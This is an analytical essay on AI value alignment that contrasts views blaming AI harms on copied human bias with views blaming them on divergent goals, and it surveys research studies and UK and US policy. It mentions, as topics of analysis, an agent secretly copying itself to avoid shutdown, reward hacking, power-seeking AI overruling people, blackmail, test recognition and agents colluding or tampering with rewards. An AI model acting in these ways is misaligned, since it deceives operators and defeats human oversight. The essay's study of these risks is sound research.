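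Some of Kazeev and Phan's evidence about what people value is weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. These respondents were describing what happens, and many of them may resent it. A better example from the same survey is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe is never justifiable.

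Their floor also lacks any principle of equality. Sixty-seven countries criminalize sex between people of the same sex, and a government could enforce such a law predictably and against everyone it covers. Kazeev and Phan don't require AI to obey every statute, but their floor provides no basis for calling this one unjust. The floor rules out bias that involves a factual error, poor performance or a breach of law, but it could allow other kinds.

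### One standard for two failures

The best argument for reconciling the reflection and divergence views is that a system can fail the values people endorse on reflection either by copying people or by defying them. Yudkowsky warned of both dangers in 2004. He wrote that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also recalled how recently Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and asked which of today's normal practices will horrify later generations. He wanted an AI's target to allow for moral growth, so that the AI would not preserve its builders' mistakes.

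An endorsed target also removes the apparent conflict over remedies. Developers no longer have to decide whether AI should be more like people or less like them. They can ask whether a change brings the system closer to what people would stand by, which may mean copying careful writers' spelling but not managers' prejudices. The proposals don't all reach this verdict equally easily, however:

| Target | Résumé screener that copies managers' prejudices | Agent that secretly copies itself to avoid shutdown |
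|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Fails if people would disown the prejudice | Fails if people would still want to be able to stop it |
| Moral graph | Fails if participants judge fair selection wiser | Fails if participants judge openness wiser |
| Prescriptive rules | Fails if a rule requires equal treatment | Fails if a rule requires it to accept shutdown |
| Kazeev and Phan's floor | Fails if it breaks the law or picks worse staff | Fails because it deceives its operators |
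| Distributional pluralism | May pass where the prejudice is common | Depends on how many people would approve |

Failures to meet the same standard can have different causes. A broken leg and an infection are both failures of health, but doctors treat them differently. In the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, one fault explained both the human bias and the divergence from human values, whereas the CoastRunners agent had no prejudice to remove.

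Aiming AI at the values people would endorse on reflection could even encourage it to seek power. A system that believes it knows those values has a reason to overrule what people say now. Yudkowsky recognised this danger among humans. He wrote that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He thought machines called for different precautions. But when nobody is sure that a machine has understood someone, that person's protest is some of the best evidence that it hasn't. It is therefore safer for people to judge AI by endorsed values than to give AI a mandate to act on them.

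### Who does the idealising?

Each of these methods leaves important choices to its designers. Yudkowsky thought programmers deserved no more say than anyone else, but admitted that they would have to choose the starting point and that their choice would greatly affect everyone. He didn't know whether different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result. Klingefjord and colleagues shared the work among 500 people, but the team chose the three questions and defined "wiser". Giving the job to professional ethicists wouldn't solve this problem because, as Kim and colleagues point out, ethicists disagree and their intuitions are much like other people's.

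Someone also has to decide whose reflection counts, which falls on LaCroix's axis of principals. Yudkowsky's target starts from the wishes of people alive now, so animals and future generations matter only as much as those people would want them to.

The proposals differ in how easily outsiders can challenge these choices. Anyone can trace a winning value in the moral graph back to the participants who expressed it. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators contest it. An extrapolated volition would be much harder to challenge, because its most distant results might make no sense to anyone alive.

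### Does reflection converge?

The moral graph provides some evidence that people can agree more than their slogans suggest. Even on abortion, participants across the political spectrum converged on some values. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, where judgements of which value was wiser led back to the starting value. They left out about 4% of cases because they could not resolve the conflict.

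This falls well short of showing that humanity's values converge. An arrow needed only a majority, so a large minority could disagree with it. The participants were also deciding how a chatbot should talk to a girl considering an abortion. People can agree that it should help her think for herself and still disagree about whether abortion should be legal. All the participants were American, and the team doesn't know whether the method would work as well in countries such as Nigeria or China.

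Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that reflection doesn't converge. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves developers without a target on the questions people fight over. Overton or steerable pluralism would be a reasonable fallback for those questions.

People may not need to agree on everything to condemn the worst failures. Those who disagree about abortion can agree that machines shouldn't seize power and that employers shouldn't reject applicants because of their race, even if they disagree about what else counts as discrimination.

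### Are our reflective judgements biased too?

People who reflect on their values could also converge on mistaken ones. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines the argument that natural selection gave people many of their values because those values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, not because they were true. The paper illustrates this with a person who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone slipped them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but the person has lost their reason for holding it.

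Some versions of this *evolutionary debunking* argument target a few values, such as favouring one's own species, while others target all of morality. Dale and Saad call the arguments extremely controversial, but point out that even an unsound argument may reduce people's confidence in a moral view.

One reply is that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do, so explaining where they came from doesn't refute them. Dale and Saad answer that evolution could still matter, because people might abandon a value once they learned its origins. If AI aims at the values people endorse on reflection, the history of those values is one more thing to reflect on. People who learned that their distrust of outsiders began as a survival strategy might decide to resist it, so debunking could help correct social bias.

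Reflection could also take an AI too far. It might learn to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty, and then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. A model that behaved well in testing could change its values if it first encountered such arguments after deployment. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because people can correct an outdated value later but may not survive a disastrous new one.

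They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test this, researchers could show three versions of GPT-4 fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the decision required consensus, one vote against would save the person.

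The paper describes this test but reports no results. Dale and Saad recognise that a parliament that does nothing when its members disagree would also be dangerous on a motorway. Giving the members different instructions would not necessarily make them independent, either. Laurito and colleagues found that every model they tested favoured machine-written text, and three copies of one model would probably have even more in common.

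### Can developers train for a target nobody can observe?

No dataset records what humanity would want after ideal reflection, so developers have to use a proxy. Dale and Saad find the same difficulty in the narrower case of debunking arguments. Experts respond to these arguments in conflicting ways, so a model has no agreed behaviour to imitate, and ordinary raters have no training in judging them.

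Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the wisest value for each situation in the moral graph and having people or another model rate answers by how well they fit it. They left the training for later work. Kazeev and Phan prefer real outcomes, such as bankruptcy, because flattery can sway raters but can't change what happened. Outcomes can take years to appear, however, and developers still have to choose which ones to measure. Measuring only whether a business succeeds, for example, would miss a founder's later regret about how it succeeded.

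Anthropic reduced blackmail by training a model on examples that included ethical reasons, which suggests that developers can train a model towards principles they have written down. But written principles are a proxy for what people would endorse on reflection, and the model may learn something else that fits the same examples, as the CoinRun agent did. This is why Yudkowsky didn't consider choosing the target the hardest part of the problem. He compared arguing about it to planning the victory party before the revolution, because a designer's good intentions make no difference if nobody can give the machine a stable goal.

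Developers can observe some reflection directly, because people can report judgements that are only a short step from their present ones. A company could explain to users how its feed chooses posts, let them try an alternative for a month, and ask which they want to keep. It could show managers a gap in interview rates and ask whether they stand by it. These answers would be better evidence of endorsed values than clicks. But if developers used them as a reward, a capable system could learn to influence what people say after reflecting, just as a feed can influence what they click on.

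## What does each view imply for research priorities?

Finding out what people would stand by on reflection takes money and skilled researchers, as does every other remedy for the dangers of AI. People who disagree about where those dangers come from therefore tend to disagree about what to fund first.

### What each view would fund first

Someone who holds the reflection view would start with systems already in use. Independent *audits* can show whether a hiring program or a risk score treats some groups worse, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the hospital algorithm. *Participation* gives people affected by a system a say in its design, or in whether it is built at all. They need that say because the people who make those choices seldom bear the consequences. *Liability* rules make companies pay for the harm their products cause. If the DAIR group is right that the harms follow from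 decisions made for profit, companies won't adopt a fairer training method unless it is profitable, and liability can make it so.

Someone who holds the divergence view would start with systems still in training. *Interpretability* researchers try to read a model's internal calculations, since a model that hides what it is doing may pass tests of its behaviour. *Robustness* researchers try to keep a model reliable under attack or in unfamiliar situations, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in a new place. *Oversight* researchers look for ways to supervise work that is too fast or too difficult for people to check directly. On this view the work has to come early because, while a hospital can repair a biased algorithm after years of use, people who lost control of an AI system might have no chance to try again.

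One criticism of the ethics list, which Roytburg and Miller describe as a scoping argument, is that its calls for justice or inclusivity can be too vague for an engineer to act on. That is sometimes true, but Obermeyer and colleagues turned a complaint about unequal care into a new target for the algorithm and measured the improvement. The usual complaint about the safety list, the distraction argument, is that it takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Both criticisms would matter less if the two fields worked closely together.

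### How far apart are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "disparate impact" for ethics, and had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They then built a network connecting authors who had written a paper together. In 83.1% of these collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field.

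Part of that figure comes from the method. The team assigned researchers to a field by the vocabulary of their papers, so writing a safety paper together makes both co-authors more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. The team tested its result by shuffling the labels at random, which doesn't correct for this.

The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics to 5% of papers, but the underlying result is about authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. The whole network depends on a few prolific people, and the division between safety and ethics adds very little to that dependence.

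Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence of separation. But the share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers (15.0%). The study also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research first appears, and co-authorship doesn't measure who reads whom.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high, they sorted the 3,536 papers with available texts into four groups:

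| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines the fields | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging ones.

The 95.4% figure is easy to overinterpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score can't show that an omission was deliberate. A paper on noisy sensors, for example, has little reason to discuss racial justice. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers do mention the other field, mostly in passing.

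Researchers from the two fields engage with each other most directly on value alignment. Around 31% of the bridging papers covered moral reasoning and 25% covered reward models, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each. The confrontational papers covered these subjects at least as often, so researchers from the two fields both cooperate and disagree about whose values a system should learn. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers covered robustness against attack, compared with about 20% of disengaged papers.

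The scoring is only moderately reliable. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement with the language model had kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so the final figures are not an independent check. The researchers also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for work connecting the fields.

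Neither study shows that the separation does harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that separate communities can usefully pursue independent lines of work. The separation is a disadvantage when both fields work on the same problem without learning from each other.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. The DAIR group had made a similar complaint about the pause letter a few months earlier.

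*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

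Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms, and in the first experiment concern about AI's capacity for present harm rose by 0.18 points. All the groups in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

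In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes put it better when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

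The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a handful of headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of news coverage or any effect on funding. A survey participant can worry about both dangers at once, but a foundation has to divide its money between them. The participants also don't decide which grants to award, which doctoral students to hire or which bills to debate.

To test whether safety research has taken money from ethics research, researchers would need grant records from before and after 2023. The distraction argument needs evidence that existing funders moved money from ethics to safety. If new donors paid for the growth in safety research, ethics research may have lost nothing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding either, though they suspect that it may be a primary cause of the hostility between the fields.

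Talking about present harms may even help people who fear extinction win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. A campaign that wins support by talking about jobs would still have to persuade those supporters to care about AI takeover.

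### What governments have chosen

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work on risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

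The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in a written statement published by the UK Parliament that the institute's new name reflected priorities it had always had. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them.

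The change only partly favored the divergence view, because most of the dangers on the institute's list involve criminals or hostile states using AI that does what they ask.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that restricts which language models US federal agencies may buy. Models must be truthful and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when asked for pictures of them.

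This treats bias mainly as something developers add when they try to correct a model. Such bias does exist, and overcorrection may explain Karvonen and Marks's finding that models favoured Black applicants and women. But the order's definition of DEI also covers the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". An honest explanation of why the hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs would have to mention unequal access to care and, possibly, doctors' attitudes. The order's first condition seems to require that explanation, but a cautious company might worry that giving it would break the second.

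The order applies only to government purchases of AI, and officials have spent over a year working out what it means. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) describes White House budget office guidance that lets agencies ask sellers for evaluations of a model's bias. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that gave DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft removed that example but made the duty to comply stricter.

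The final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, is milder. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that the clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants officials to test for bias but said she didn't know exactly what that phrase means.

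The order remains in force. The Pentagon's own contract templates date from 20 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). They give a company 15 business days to respond to a written complaint about a model's output (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). The administration's March 2026 proposals for national AI legislation leave out algorithmic discrimination. Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that officials have recast reducing bias as political interference.

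Britain's October 2026 budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million, after what The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes as months of growing concern over incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents, a task much closer to the divergence view's concerns than the crimes listed in 2025. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury also promises £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry, which addresses the reflection view's economic concerns. But *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry body techUK, counts over £415 million for AI security and mentions no funding for research on bias.

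These decisions fit the distraction argument poorly, because a government can neglect the reflection view's priorities without accepting the divergence view. In Britain, one institute did drop bias from its work to focus on security, but ministers justified this by citing crime and national security, not human extinction. The American administration turned against work on bias because it considers much of it ideological.

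### Research that serves both views

Some research would be worth funding whichever view is right:

| Research problem | Use against social bias | Use against unwanted goals |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to train for | Predict patients' illness instead of their cost | Reward more of what people want, so that less is left to suffer |
| Curating training data | Find out whom the data leave out or misrepresent | Reduce the examples of badly behaved AI that a model could imitate |
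| Eliciting values | Learn which groups' views an average rating hides | Give the system a better account of what people want |
| Interpretability | Find and remove a model's internal signals for race and gender | Find signs that a model is deceiving people or suspects a test |
| Checking the tests | Find out whether a fairness score predicts fair treatment | Find out whether a low cheating rate means honesty or concealment |

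For data curation, the evidence on the right-hand side comes mainly from Tice and colleagues' work with small models. The evidence that interpretability can serve both purposes is stronger. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by editing a model's internal activity, and Anthropic's researchers used a similar intervention to stop a model from recognising a test.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity is working out what tests of AI can establish. Of the papers on each side that engaged with the other field or combined the two, about three-quarters discussed this problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also want researchers to study how safeguards interfere with one another. One paper they cite notes that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success.

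One review found just six papers that connected the fields on the risks from many AI systems acting together. If employers all used hiring programs built on the same model, one flaw could lead all of them to reject the same applicant. A shared flaw could also make many AI agents fail or misbehave at once.

Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) while treating groups fairly. This would expose trade-offs between the two aims, provided that testers published a separate score for each. Developers could raise a combined score by improving whichever half was easier.

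Other problems matter mostly to one side. Better alignment won't raise the wages of people who label data, cut a data centre's emissions or let people appeal against automated decisions. More accurate face recognition could even make surveillance worse. Similarly, consulting the public won't reveal whether a model's written reasoning is honest, or stop agents from colluding or tampering with their own rewards. Some work may reduce one danger but worsen the other. For example, making AI more obedient reduces the risk of takeover but gives more power to whoever owns the system.

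Whether shared problems should come first depends on how much a shared project would achieve and how the funder weighs the two dangers. Suppose a funder can support only one of three projects. An audit programme would reduce present harm by 10 units and do nothing about loss of control. An interpretability project would reduce the risk of loss of control by 10 units and do nothing about present harm. A shared project would reduce each by 6 units. If the funder gives present harm a weight of *w* and loss of control a weight of 1 − *w*, the projects are worth 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 6. The shared project is best only if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6, so a funder who cares much more about one danger should choose the project that specialises in it. If the shared project reduced each danger by only 4 units, it would never be the best choice.

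The example leaves out what others already fund. Extra money usually achieves more where little has been spent, so a funder should also look for problems that both communities have neglected.

### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They call alignment "only one part" of a broad portfolio of defences. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, which plans to measure AI's benefits and harms, study disruption to jobs and propose reforms to institutions.

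In October 2026, for example, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times. Aligning the models better would not have removed the flaws. The websites' owners needed people who could repair the sites quickly and a way to keep essential services running in the meantime.

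Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, offers an explanation for the neglect. Safety policies for the most advanced AI concentrate on preventing failures, through tests before release and limits on use, and do little to prepare a joint response for when prevention fails. Everyone benefits a little from such preparation, but only a few pay for it, so too little of it happens. Mengesha recommends borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree in advance what each will do and coordinate through permanent bodies.

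Resilience could help with both kinds of failure. If a benefits office keeps staff who can decide cases by hand and reopen old ones, it can limit the damage from a program that discriminates or an agent that sabotages the office's records. But people can recover only while they still have control, so for someone who thinks a takeover is likely and permanent, resilience can only supplement prevention. Supporters of the reflection view have a different reason for caution. The DAIR group disliked the pause letter's talk of "adapting" to AI, and public spending on resilience could leave companies free to cause damage that everyone else pays to repair. Liability rules would move some of that cost back to the companies.

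Resilience may not stay neglected. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, gives societal resilience its own chapter, alongside risk assessment, system development and control. In WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Britain's AI minister calls for a "whole-society approach" to resilience. But most of Britain's new security money so far is for defending against cyber-attacks and biological threats. If an automated system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person needs an official with the time and authority to overrule it, and this money will do little to provide one.
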